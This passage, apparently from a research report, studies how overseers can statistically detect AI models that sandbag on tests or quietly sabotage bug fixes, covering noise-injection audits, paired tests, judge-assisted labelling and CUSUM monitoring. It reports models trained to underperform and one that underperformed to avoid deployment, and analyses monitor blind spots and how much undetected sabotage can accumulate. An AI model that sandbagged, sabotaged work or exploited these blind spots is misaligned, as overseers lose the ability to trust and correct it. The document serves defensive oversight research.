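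Their measure is the improvement ratio, the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. The ratio was between about 1.2 and 10.3 for models told to answer badly, and never above 1.15 for the same models under ordinary instructions. The method also worked on one model that wasn't told to underperform but did so after reading that good results would prevent its deployment. Noise raised its score on 30 mathematics problems from 67% to 100%.

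Taylor and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they tried a version of the method after their game. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but that shows only that the averages differ. If the reported spreads, 0.116 and 0.076, are standard deviations, a randomly chosen sandbagging case would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen non-sandbagging case only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

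They call the method unreliable because noise often improved performance in both situations, and a model could improve because something innocent had kept it from showing its full ability. They also found it hard to set a threshold, and testing many noise levels with several random seeds takes a lot of compute. Some of the improvement in honest models may be luck, since the ratio uses the best of many scores.

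In the running example, noise that removed all the sabotage without otherwise harming performance would raise the success rate from 88% to 90%. That is an improvement ratio of 1.023, which is smaller than the average ratio Taylor and colleagues measured when models were not sandbagging.

### Underperformance on tests and sabotage of real work

The auditing game and the noise experiments both concern tests of ability. A model that sandbags on such a test makes itself look weak, perhaps so that developers will release it with fewer safeguards. A model that sabotages real work, by contrast, needs to look competent enough to keep the job, so it might show its full ability on every test and do slightly worse on the bug fixes. Anthropic's 2024 evaluations similarly treated hidden capabilities and sabotaged code as separate risks.

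The evidence from tests therefore carries over only partly. Test questions have known answers, so the blue team could measure each model's performance exactly and had correct examples to train on. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, note in an online summary of the game that open-ended work such as research might be harder to audit because good performance is harder to define. Bug fixes fall in between, since automated checks can catch some failures.

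Real saboteurs could also be easier to catch than Cedar. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, whereas a model that decided for itself when to underperform might have to reason about it in writing, which a monitor could read. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the saboteurs did not try to hide, and the auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of them and below 50% for the benign models.

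### Why a significant drop may still be unlikely to be deliberate

If the overseer has a good baseline and its test raises an alarm, the chance that the model is sabotaging its work depends on how likely sabotage was before the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts its argument about sabotage from such prior expectations, which it bases partly on experience with earlier models and on what training rewards. According to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance.

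For illustration, say that in a given month there is a 1% chance of a deliberate 2-point drop, a 10% chance of an accidental drop of the same size, and an 89% chance of no change. The test has 80% power against either kind of drop and a 5% significance level. Bayes' rule gives the probability of sabotage after an alarm as

P(sabotage | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.89 × 0.05)

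which is about 6%. The probability of an accidental drop is 60%, and the probability that nothing has changed is 34%. The alarm has made sabotage six times as likely as before, but an accident is still ten times as likely as sabotage.

More labels would help to rule out chance but not accidents. Even a perfect test, with 100% power and no false alarms, would leave the probability of sabotage at 1 in 11, or 9%. The odds of sabotage against accident change only if the evidence is more likely under one than the other:

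odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | sabotage) / P(evidence | accident)

An alarm is equally likely under sabotage and under an accident, so the last fraction is 1. Suppose an investigation finds that the extra failures are concentrated in work on monitoring tools, and that this pattern is 20 times as likely under sabotage as under an accident. The odds of sabotage against accident would then rise from 1:10 to 2:1.

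An alarm can even be slight evidence against sabotage. If raters flag only 20% of sabotaged episodes but 70% of ordinary failures, a test with 5,890 labels has about 80% power against an accidental drop and only 11% against a deliberate one. An alarm would lower the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 0.9%, because most alarms would come from faults raters are good at noticing.

These results depend on the invented starting probabilities. An overseer who thought sabotage was as likely as an accident would be much more worried by the same alarm, and there is little data for judging which starting probabilities are more accurate.

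### Retraining without a verdict on intent

A company that wants better bug fixes may not need to know whether the model is failing deliberately. After the alarm above, there is a 66% chance that performance really has dropped, and the company could reasonably retrain the model on that basis alone. To do so, it needs examples of better work, or labels that reliably favour better work over worse. If retraining lowers the failure rate from 12% to 10%, it removes the excess failures whether or not they were deliberate.

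This also offers a way to deal with degradation that has been present from the first day. The overseer doesn't have to know that an honest model would fail only 10% of the time, as long as training rewards work that is better than the model's current output.

The auditing game supports this approach for tests with known answers. Training on one correct example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but could not reliably distinguish them from benign models. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary for general readers, concludes that such training could eliminate sandbagging even where nobody can confirm it. Taylor and Bloom point out that a password-locked model has the same basic structure as an honest model that needs a better prompt, since both perform better under some condition that the tester hasn't found.

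That similarity may make the result too optimistic, because a model with its own reasons for holding back might resist training more than a password-locked one. It could perform well whenever it suspected it was being trained and keep sabotaging other work, or it could refuse to explore better behaviour during training. Even Oak, which had no such strategy, kept underperforming on hacking challenges after training on other kinds of task. For open-ended work, the company may have no correct examples to train on, and training on labels from raters who miss the sabotage would reward it.

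Intent still matters for decisions other than retraining. AISI notes that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. If a software fault caused the extra failures, the company can fix it and carry on, but if the model caused them deliberately, the company would also have reason to recheck work that its raters had passed.

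## Getting more information from the same number of labels

Majority voting makes verdicts more accurate, but it takes extra labels. An overseer with only 200 labels a day can also choose more carefully which episodes to label and what to compare them with. How many labels this saves depends on where the extra failures occur. We again assume labels are perfect unless we say otherwise.

### Paired comparison

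When the overseer had to measure both failure rates, the running example took 3,025 episodes from each model. The two models did different tasks, so one of them might simply have been given harder ones. In a paired comparison both models do the same tasks, and the overseer works with the difference between their results on each task. If A and B are 1 when the respective model fails and 0 when it succeeds, the variance of that difference is

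Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the models tend to fail the same tasks, and it then reduces the noise.

Suppose the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5. Out of 100 tasks, both models fail about 6, only the degraded model fails another 6, and only the honest model fails 4. Tasks with the same result for both models add nothing to the difference, so the noise comes from about 10 tasks, compared with about 20 if the models' failures were unrelated. The overseer therefore needs about 1,520 pairs, or 3,040 labels instead of 6,050.

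Miller recommends pairing wherever possible, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. In his formula, too, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. His worked example gives a reduction of only a third, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Correcting the error lowers the number of questions needed from 969 to about 727.

A correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic for bug fixes. Our earlier example of repeated attempts assumed a correlation of 0.2 between two attempts by the same model at the same task, and attempts by two different models are unlikely to be more strongly correlated. At 0.2, the overseer would need about 2,420 pairs, a reduction of a fifth.

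Pairing also helps when tasks are scarce. Making ten attempts at each task multiplied the required sample by 2.8 because failures clustered on hard tasks. A paired comparison cancels out task difficulty, so 242 tasks with ten attempts by each model would be about as informative as 2,420 tasks with one attempt by each, but only if the degradation is about the same on every task.

Rater errors remove most of the benefit of pairing. With the running example's raters, a correlation of 0.5 between true results becomes about 0.13 between flags, so pairing reduces the labels needed per model by 13%, from 11,890 to 10,380. The saving would be larger if a rater who misjudges one model's fix to a bug tends to misjudge the other's in the same way.

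Pairing also requires an honest model that can do today's tasks, such as a saved copy of the original version. It can reduce power if the two models tend to fail different tasks, because their scores then have negative covariance. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that theory alone cannot settle whether pairing helps, but finds it generally better on six sets of machine-translation data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which pairing made comparisons several times more powerful. A gain that large requires strongly correlated scores, which might come from averaging many answers to each question.

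### Separate tests for different types of task

Stratification means dividing episodes into groups, such as types of task, and labelling a set number from each, so that the sample can't contain too many hard tasks by chance. This alone saves few labels. If half the tasks had a 2% failure rate and the other half 18%, the overseer would need about 7% fewer labels.

Testing each group separately can save far more labels. Suppose the groups are 100 equally common types of task, and a model's failure rate on one type rises from 10% to 30%. Its overall failure rate rises only from 10% to 10.2%. A pooled test, which ignores the types, would need about 140,000 labels to detect that change, or nearly two years of labelling at 200 a day.

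With a separate test for each type, the overseer is looking for a 20-point rise. But 100 tests at the 5% level would produce five false alarms on average for an honest model, and almost always at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.05%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. This raises the multiplier z_α from 1.645 to 3.29, and the formula for a known baseline then gives about 47 labels per type, or 4,700 in all. The normal approximation is rough for such small samples, and an exact calculation gives about 60 per type, or 6,000 in all, which would still take only a month.

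The same tests are poor at detecting a drop that affects every type equally. If all 100 types go from 10% to 12%, a pooled test on 4,700 labels will almost certainly raise an alarm, but there is only about a 25% chance that any of the separate tests will. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of drop to expect can guard against both by running both kinds of test on the same labels and splitting the 5% significance level between them. Detecting the even 2-point drop then takes about 1,855 labels instead of 1,470, and detecting the single bad type takes 51 per type instead of 47.

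Comparing several models raises the same problem of multiple tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models, or 15 pairs, on 1,497 shared questions. It found that claims about which of two models was better held up only when the analysis both used pairing and corrected for the number of comparisons.

Separate tests also depend on having the right categories, and the wrong ones can make detection harder. Suppose the company sorts its bug fixes into 100 groups by customer, but the model sabotages fixes to logging code, which make up 1% of every customer's work. Each group's failure rate then rises from 10% to 10.2%. For an 80% chance that at least one group's test raises an alarm, the overseer would need nearly 3 million labels, about 20 times as many as with the pooled test.

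Broader categories are a compromise. If the types were grouped into 20 categories of five, the failure rate in the category containing the affected type would rise to 14%. Detecting this takes about 800 labels per category, or 16,000 in all. That is more than three times as many as the exact categories require but far fewer than 140,000.

The overseer might instead look through the failures and notice that many involve logging code. Testing that category on the same labels would be misleading, because a search through enough categories will always find one that looks bad. The overseer can still use the pattern as a hypothesis to test on new episodes. This takes only one test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and labelling about 20 new logging fixes would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 30%. The model produces ten such fixes a day, so the check takes two days.

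### When a few types get moderately worse

A model might also become moderately worse at several types of task. The unaffected types then dilute the rise in the pooled rate, and no single type may look bad enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold. Donoho and Jin (2004) developed a method called higher criticism in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. It tests whether unusually many types seem somewhat bad. One application they suggest is finding secret communications that slightly raise the power at a few unknown radio frequencies.

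The idea goes back to a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

To apply the method, the overseer calculates a p-value for each type, which is the chance that an honest model would produce at least as many failures. If there are m types and p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value, the test statistic is

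HC = max over i of √m × ( i/m − p₍ᵢ₎ ) / √( p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎) )

with the maximum taken over the smaller p-values only. Each term compares the share of types with p-values up to p₍ᵢ₎ with the share expected by chance, measured in standard errors. If five of 100 types have p-values of 0.01 or less, where chance would produce one, the term is about 4. The alarm threshold has to allow for taking the largest of many terms. Donoho and Jin also found that a single tiny p-value can dominate the statistic, so for moderate samples they recommend ignoring p-values below 1/m.

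Their theory describes what happens as the number of tests grows without limit. Suppose m^(1−β) of the tests are affected, each by √(2r ln m) standard errors, so that a larger β means fewer affected tests and a larger r means stronger effects. Higher criticism then succeeds if

r > β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾

whereas looking only at the single largest difference requires r > (1 − √(1 − β))². At a β of 0.6, the two limits are 0.10 and 0.135, so higher criticism can detect weaker effects. No method works below the first limit. When β is above ¾, the largest difference is just as good as higher criticism. When β is below ½, enough tests are affected for a pooled test to become useful. With 100 types, the range in which higher criticism should beat both is roughly 3 to 10 affected types.

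One of Donoho and Jin's simulations shows why the method works. Of its million tests, a thousand had a real effect, each of about 2 standard errors. We calculate that a pooled test at the 5% level would detect these effects about 65% of the time, and a test of the largest difference about 43%. But about 233 unaffected tests should exceed 3.5 standard errors by chance, and about 72 affected tests should exceed it too. Those extra 72 are nearly five times the standard deviation of the number expected by chance.

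With only 100 types, the advantage largely disappears. Suppose the rate in each of five types rises by 2 standard errors, which is from 10% to about 19% with 47 labels per type. The pooled test then has about 26% power, and a test based on the largest difference has about 43%. Counting the types that are more than about 2 standard errors above normal also gives about 43%. Higher criticism, which has to allow for trying many cut-offs, is unlikely to do much better. Donoho and Jin leave open whether their theory describes small samples well. In their calculations for one weaker effect, the expected signal is below the alarm threshold even with ten billion tests.

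Higher criticism doesn't require the overseer to guess how many types are affected or how badly. But as *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) notes, it does assume that the distribution of results without any effect is known, which here means knowing an honest model's failure rate on every type. It also can't identify which types are affected, only detect that something is wrong. Methods that control the false discovery rate list suspicious types and cap the expected share of mistaken entries, but Donoho and Jin prove that, in the limit, these methods are no better at detecting that anything is wrong than a test based on the largest difference.

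### Combining an automated judge with human labels

The methods so far ignore the 800 episodes a day that nobody labels. An AI judge could grade all of them cheaply, but its verdicts may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to remove this bias. Its estimate of the failure rate is

p̂ = (λ/N) Σ gⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − λgᵢ)

where the first sum covers the N episodes that only the judge has graded and the second covers the n episodes that humans have labelled as well. The human label y and the judge's verdict g are 1 for a failed episode and 0 for a good one, and λ is the weight given to the judge.

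Suppose λ is 1 and the judge flags 18% of the 800 unlabelled episodes. It flags 16% of the 200 labelled episodes, but the human labels show that only 12% failed. The judge's rate is 4 points too high on the labelled episodes, so the estimated overall failure rate is 18% minus 4 points, or 14%.

This gives the right answer on average, however bad the judge is, provided that the human labels are correct and come from a random sample. The overseer doesn't have to assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every model, which is the assumption that made the earlier corrections wrong. If the judge misses sabotage that the human raters catch, the second sum includes those misses.

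The weight matters because a poor judge can add more noise than it removes. With the best λ, which is Cov(y, g) / ((1 + n/N) Var(g)), the variance is

Var(p̂) = (σ²/n) × ( 1 − ρ² × N/(n + N) )

where σ² is the variance of the human labels and ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. If the judge grades far more episodes than the humans do, this is close to (1 − ρ²) times the variance without a judge. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule of thumb, that the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a share of about ρ².

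A correlation of 0.7 gives a ρ² of 0.49, which cuts the human labels needed in the running example from 1,470 to about 750 at best. The example has four judge-graded episodes for every human label, so it needs about 890. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when both the labels and the judge's verdicts are pass or fail, no other unbiased method using randomly sampled labels has a lower variance, so none would need fewer labels.

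A correlation of 0.7 is also hard to reach. When 10% of episodes fail, a judge would need, for example, to flag 70% of the failures and only 2.5% of the other episodes. A judge with the same error rates as the human raters in the running example has a correlation of about 0.49 (ρ² = 0.24). A judge that passed everything would not reduce the number of labels needed, even though it would agree with the true labels 90% of the time.

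The human labels have to be good too. Even a perfect judge has a correlation of only 0.49 with the error-prone human raters in the running example, so it could reduce the 5,890 labels they need by at most 24%. The method also corrects the judge towards the raters' labels, so if the raters consistently miss a fault, the estimate will miss it too. Planting known faults might reveal whether the raters are missing them.

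Rare failures reduce the savings further. If only 1% of episodes fail, the judge that flags 70% of failures and 2.5% of good work has a ρ² of 0.15. Chen and colleagues had this problem with skin images, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. Their best classifier distinguished images with melanoma from those without it fairly well, but reduced the number of labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. In a cell classification task where the two types were about equally common, the best predictions reduced the number from 785 to 306.

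### Tests on language models

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit for judging the most capable models. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, ρ² is at most one half, and adding the judge helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, strong judges stayed below this limit except when they graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, GPT-4 came close to the limit for some models but never reached it.

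Letting a judge express its uncertainty as a probability helped somewhat. With this change, Llama 3.1 405B slightly more than doubled the effective number of labels when it judged a model that was 5% less accurate, but not when it judged a stronger one. These models are old, but newer judges face the same limit if the models they evaluate have improved as well. The main exception is work that is much easier to check than to do, which may include some bug fixes but probably not faults designed to escape notice.

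Gao and colleagues combined the method with pairing to compare machine-translation systems. The benefit then depends on how closely the judge's score differences track the human ones. A judge that distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones but is poor at telling which of two fixes is worse will reduce the number of pairs needed only slightly. If the correlation between the differences were 0.7, the running example would need about 775 pairs instead of 1,520. Even a judge that tended to prefer the worse output would help, because the weight λ can be negative.

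*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) studied combining a cheap, weak rater with an expensive, strong one. The benefit depended on how often the weak rater was wrong, how much the strong rater's scores varied, and whether the weak rater's errors were concentrated in some episodes. If they are, an overseer can send those episodes to the strong rater.

### Targeted sampling

So far the human labels have come from random samples, but many of them confirm what the judge already got right. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) instead recommends labelling more of the cases on which the judge is uncertain. Each episode i has its own known probability πᵢ of being labelled, and the estimate is

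p̂ = (1/M) Σ [ hᵢ + (yᵢ − hᵢ) ξᵢ/πᵢ ]

where the sum covers all M episodes, hᵢ is the judge's estimate of the chance that the episode failed, and ξᵢ is 1 if a human labels it and 0 otherwise. Dividing by πᵢ makes each labelled episode stand in for the similar ones that nobody labelled. According to *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026), the best probabilities for estimating an average are proportional to the typical size of the judge's error.

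The judge that flags 70% of failures and 2.5% of good work flags about 92 of an honest model's 1,000 episodes, and 76% of those flagged episodes failed, compared with 3.3% of the rest. Whether an episode failed is less certain in the flagged group, so the best plan is to label about 42% of the flagged episodes and 18% of the others, or roughly 39 and 161 labels.

Without the reweighting, these labels would overstate the honest model's failure rate. About 35 of the 200 labelled episodes would be failures, giving a rate of 17.5%. Counting each flagged episode as 2.4 episodes and each unflagged one as 5.6 brings the estimate back to 10%.

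Targeting only modestly reduces the number of labels needed to detect the 2-point drop, from about 890 with the same judge and random sampling to about 810. The reduction would be larger if the judge's errors were concentrated in a small, recognisable part of the work.

Targeting can also create a blind spot. If the overseer never labels episodes that the judge confidently passes, the labels will miss any sabotage in them, and reweighting cannot correct for this. Very small labelling probabilities cause a milder problem. An episode with a 1% chance of being labelled counts as 100 episodes if it is chosen, so a single failure among such episodes can change the estimate substantially. Giving every episode a minimum probability of, say, 10% would limit both problems but make the sampling somewhat less efficient.

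The overseer also has to fix the probabilities before seeing the labels, or use an analysis that allows for updating them. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that estimating the best probabilities from the same data creates dependencies that complicate the inference. Most applications to AI evaluation avoid this problem by using a fixed sampling plan, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

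| Method | Gain in the running example | Main assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | 1,520 pairs instead of 3,025 episodes from each model, at a correlation of 0.5 | An honest model can do the same tasks, and both models find the same ones hard | Rater errors cut the saving to about 13% |
| Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction | 4,700 labels instead of 140,000 when one type in 100 gets much worse | The affected type is one of the chosen categories | The drop is spread evenly or cuts across the categories |
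| Higher criticism | No need to guess how many types are affected or how badly | The honest failure rate of every type is known | Little advantage with only 100 types |
| Prediction-powered inference | 750 to 890 human labels instead of 1,470, at a correlation of 0.7 | Human labels are correct and randomly sampled | The judge is weak, failures are rare, or raters miss the fault |
| Targeted sampling | About 810 human labels instead of 890 | Every episode has a known, non-zero chance of being labelled | Sabotage falls where labelling is very unlikely |

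## How long detection takes and how much harm comes first

A degraded model keeps failing bug fixes while the overseer collects evidence. To estimate how many fixes it fails in that time, we use the running example's ordinary raters, who flag 70% of failures and 10% of good work, with one rater per episode. Unless we say otherwise, we assume raters flag the extra failures caused by degradation as often as ordinary failures.

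### From labels to excess failures

A 2-point drop produces 20 excess failures a day, meaning failed episodes that an honest model of the same ability would not have produced. With these raters, the overseer needs 5,890 labels to detect the drop. Collecting them takes 29 days, and by then there have been about 590 excess failures.

| Rise in failure rate | Labels needed | Days | Excess failures a day | Excess failures before detection |
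|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 680 | 3.4 | 60 | 200 |
| 4 points | 1,500 | 7.5 | 40 | 300 |
| 2 points | 5,890 | 29 | 20 | 590 |
| 1 point | 23,300 | 117 | 10 | 1,170 |
| 0.5 points | 92,800 | 464 | 5 | 2,320 |

Small drops therefore do more harm before detection than large ones. If the model completes R episodes a day and raters label L of them, collecting n labels takes n/L days, and the number of excess failures in that time is

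H = δ × R × n / L

The required n is roughly C/δ², where C depends on the raters and on the chosen error rates (about 2.3 here). Substituting this gives

H ≈ (R/L) × C / δ

Halving the drop halves the daily harm but quadruples the time to detection, so the total doubles.

The daily workload affects the number of excess failures before detection only through R/L, the number of episodes per label. A company ten times as large that also labelled a fifth of its episodes would have the same 590 excess failures, but within three days. Labelling every episode would reduce that number to about 118.

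These totals assume that the test succeeds on the first attempt, which it does 80% of the time. An overseer who repeated it on fresh batches of 5,890 labels would need 1.25 batches on average, and about 740 excess failures would occur before detection.

### The limit set by the horizon

A half-point drop takes 464 days to detect, and the company may have replaced the model by then. If it uses each model for a year, it collects 73,000 labels in that time, enough to reliably detect a drop of about 0.56 points. A drop of that size adds about 2,060 failures to the 36,500 that an honest model would have produced.

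This is roughly the most harm a steady drop can do in a year without being reliably detectable from the labels. A larger drop does more harm each day, but the overseer can detect it sooner. A smaller one may continue all year but does less harm in total. A drop of 0.3 points, for example, would cause about 1,100 excess failures, and the year-end test would have only a 38% chance of detecting it.

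The ceiling grows with the square root of time. After four years instead of one, the smallest detectable drop halves to 0.28 points, but the model completes four times as many episodes, so the ceiling doubles to about 4,110. Doubling the number of labels a day would lower the one-year ceiling by only 29%, to about 1,450.

The test misses a 0.56-point drop one time in five, so excess failures can exceed the ceiling. The ceiling also depends heavily on how much sabotage the raters catch. If they flagged only 20% of sabotaged episodes, the smallest detectable drop would be 3.4 points and the ceiling about 12,350 excess failures. Rating standards would also have to stay very steady for a year, because a rise in the raters' false-alarm rate from 10% to 10.4% would increase the flagged share by 0.34 points, as much as a 0.56-point drop does.

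### Why repeated testing inflates false alarms

Few overseers would wait 29 days before looking at the results. But if they run a 5% test every day on that day's labels, an honest model has about a 77% chance of setting off at least one false alarm within 29 days.

Testing all the labels collected so far inflates false alarms more slowly, because each day's result overlaps heavily with the previous day's. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, repeating a two-sided 5% test on accumulating data gives a 14% chance of at least one false alarm with five tests, 25% with 20, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. If testing never stops, a false alarm is certain. The measured failure rate approaches the true rate, but the gap between them, in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed limit. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this "sampling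 to a foregone conclusion".

In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) simulated 10,000 comparisons between two identical versions of a web page, each with a 10% success rate, which is similar to the failure rate in the running example. With continual checking, the share of comparisons that had produced a false alarm climbed towards 100%. They also examined 2,089 real experiments run by Adobe customers. In 308 of them, continual checking with an ordinary test found a significant difference where a method designed for continual checking did not, though nobody knows how many of those differences were real.

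Clinical trials often handle repeated looks at the data by fixing the number of looks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one than a single test would need. This works less well for an overseer who has no natural stopping date.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for data that arrive one item at a time. It keeps a running total of the evidence that a model is degraded rather than honest. In the running example, raters flag 16.0% of an honest model's episodes and 17.2% of a degraded one's, so each flag adds ln(0.172/0.160), or 0.0723, to the total and each pass adds ln(0.828/0.840), or −0.0144. One flag therefore offsets about five passes. An honest model averages 5.25 passes per flag, so its total tends to fall, while a degraded model averages 4.8, so its total tends to rise.

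The overseer stops and raises an alarm if the total reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, and stops without one if it falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. These limits give approximately 5% significance and 80% power. If the 2-point drop is present, the test takes about 3,630 labels on average, compared with 5,890 for the fixed-sample test. Collecting 3,630 labels takes 18 days, during which about 360 excess failures occur. For an honest model, the test takes about 2,600 labels on average. A single run can last much longer than these averages.

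The saving from sequential testing grows when the overseer demands lower error rates. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* compares a fair coin with one that lands heads 60% of the time, allowing a 5% chance of error in each direction. The best fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses, whereas Wald's sequential test needs an average of about 139 if the coin is biased and 138 if it is fair. Wald proved that no test with equal or lower error rates can have a smaller average sample in either case.

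Sequential testing is particularly useful when the drop is larger than expected. If the real drop is 6 points, a fixed-sample test planned for 2 points still takes 29 days, and about 1,770 excess failures occur in that time. Wald's test, also planned for 2 points, would finish in about five days, after about 320 excess failures. Wald's test does worse when the drop is smaller than planned. A 1-point drop lies about halfway between the two hypotheses, so the total has almost no tendency to rise or fall. The test then takes about 4,150 labels on average and raises an alarm only 36% of the time.

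### A drop that begins at an unknown time

Wald's test ends with one decision, but a model may work honestly for months before it degrades. If the overseer removed the lower limit and let the total keep running, a long honest record would delay detection. After 100 honest days, the total would average about −10.3. If the model's performance then dropped by 2 points, the total would take about 124 days to reach the alarm limit.

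In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, that avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

S_t = max( 0, S_{t−1} + w_t )

Here S_t is the total after t labels and w_t is the score for the latest label, which is 0.0723 for a flag and −0.0144 for a pass. In effect, the overseer starts a new Wald test whenever the evidence favours honesty. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons' results, gives the same reason for the rule, that a surgeon's performance can deteriorate just after a series of good outcomes.

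A CUSUM runs indefinitely and cannot clear a model as honest, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. The overseer chooses the average run length, which is the average time to a false alarm if nothing changes, instead of a significance level. In the running example, an alarm limit of about 3.7 gives an average run length of a year. A 2-point drop would then take 26 days on average to set off an alarm in the worst case, where the total is at zero when the drop begins.

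| Average time between false alarms | Average delay for a 2-point drop | Excess failures before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9 days | 180 |
| 1 year | 26 days | 530 |
| 10 years | 47 days | 940 |

Even if false alarms are a year apart on average, they come at irregular intervals, so there is about a 63% chance of at least one in any year. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about three weeks to the detection delay. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives the general relationship: when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms and is inversely proportional to the information each observation provides about the change.

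An overseer who ran the fixed-sample test on each new batch of 5,890 labels would get a false alarm about every 590 days and take about 37 days on average to detect the drop. A CUSUM with equally rare false alarms takes about 30 days in the worst case. According to *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022), no method with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay than the CUSUM, if the overseer knows exactly how the data behave before and after the change.

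An overseer rarely knows the size of the drop, but a wrong guess adds little delay here. With a one-year run length, a CUSUM designed for a 2-point drop detects a 1-point drop in about 67 days, compared with 62 for one designed for 1 point. It would take about 141 days to detect a half-point drop. The 141 days can't be compared fairly with the 464 days in the first table, because the CUSUM would also raise an alarm about once a year for an honest model. An alarm after several months would therefore be weak evidence of a drop that small, and the overseer might reasonably dismiss it.

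A model could also degrade its work only in alternate weeks, so the total falls back in between. This would do as much harm as a steady 1-point drop and take roughly as long to detect.

These run lengths assume independent labels. Suppose each day's 200 labels come from ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, with a correlation of 0.2 between the true results within each task. The raters' random errors would reduce the correlation between flags to about 0.05, but false alarms would still come about every 146 days instead of once a year. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that monitoring of deployed language models should generally allow for such dependence, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts.

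Tasks may also become harder. Surgeons face the same problem when they take on sicker patients, and *Debate* describes a CUSUM that adjusts each score to the patient's expected risk. If the company used this method for bug fixes, a flag on a difficult type of task, where raters normally flag 40% of an honest model's work, would add 0.051 instead of 0.072, and a pass would subtract 0.036 instead of 0.014. A week of hard tasks would not look like degradation, as long as the company had estimated the expected rates correctly.

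### Tests that are valid at any stopping time

Some overseers may want the stronger guarantee that an honest model has at most a 5% chance of ever setting off an alarm, however often anyone checks. They can get it from the likelihood ratio between degradation and honesty, whose logarithm is Wald's running total. If the model is honest, this ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one coin and makes only fair bets. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The overseer can therefore raise an alarm when the ratio passes 20 and otherwise keep checking for as long as it likes.

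If the 2-point drop is present from the start, the alarm comes after about 5,700 labels on average. Reaching an 80% chance of an alarm takes about 8,180 labels, or 41 days, compared with 29 days for a fixed-sample test. But this test can keep running after that, and it will eventually detect the drop if it is real.

That calculation assumes that the overseer bets on the right size of drop. Tests that spread their bets over many sizes need more data. Maharaj and colleagues needed two to three times as large a sample as a fixed-sample test to reach the same power, which would mean 59 to 88 days in the running example. They still chose such a test for Adobe's platform, because a fixed-sample test is faster only when its users have guessed the effect size correctly.

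Such a test may not need careful tuning. In simulations in *Always Valid Inference* (2015), setting the assumed variance of effect sizes a factor of ten away from its best value added less than 10% to the average running time. *Sequential Nonparametric Testing with the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (2015) showed that a sequential test can stop roughly as early as possible without knowing the size of the effect.

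An overseer may also not know which aspect of the work will get worse. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) proposes learning from past outputs what a shift looks like, then betting more heavily on that pattern. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because each bet depends only on earlier data. By contrast, an overseer who uses a pooled failure count and notices a suspicious category has to test that category on new episodes.

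When the drop begins late, a single test of this kind has the same weakness as Wald's total, because the gambler loses money for as long as the model is honest. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bet with every observation and combining the bets. Their method controls the average run length without assuming a particular distribution or independent observations. As an example, they monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers' points margins, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games. The method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

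The choice between the two kinds of guarantee depends on how disruptive a false alarm would be. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm often means a longer delay than controlling the average run length. If the company responds to an alarm with a few days of extra labelling, one false alarm a year causes little disruption. If it withdraws the model, a slower test may be preferable, even though more excess failures would occur before detection.

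### Waiting for labels and outcomes

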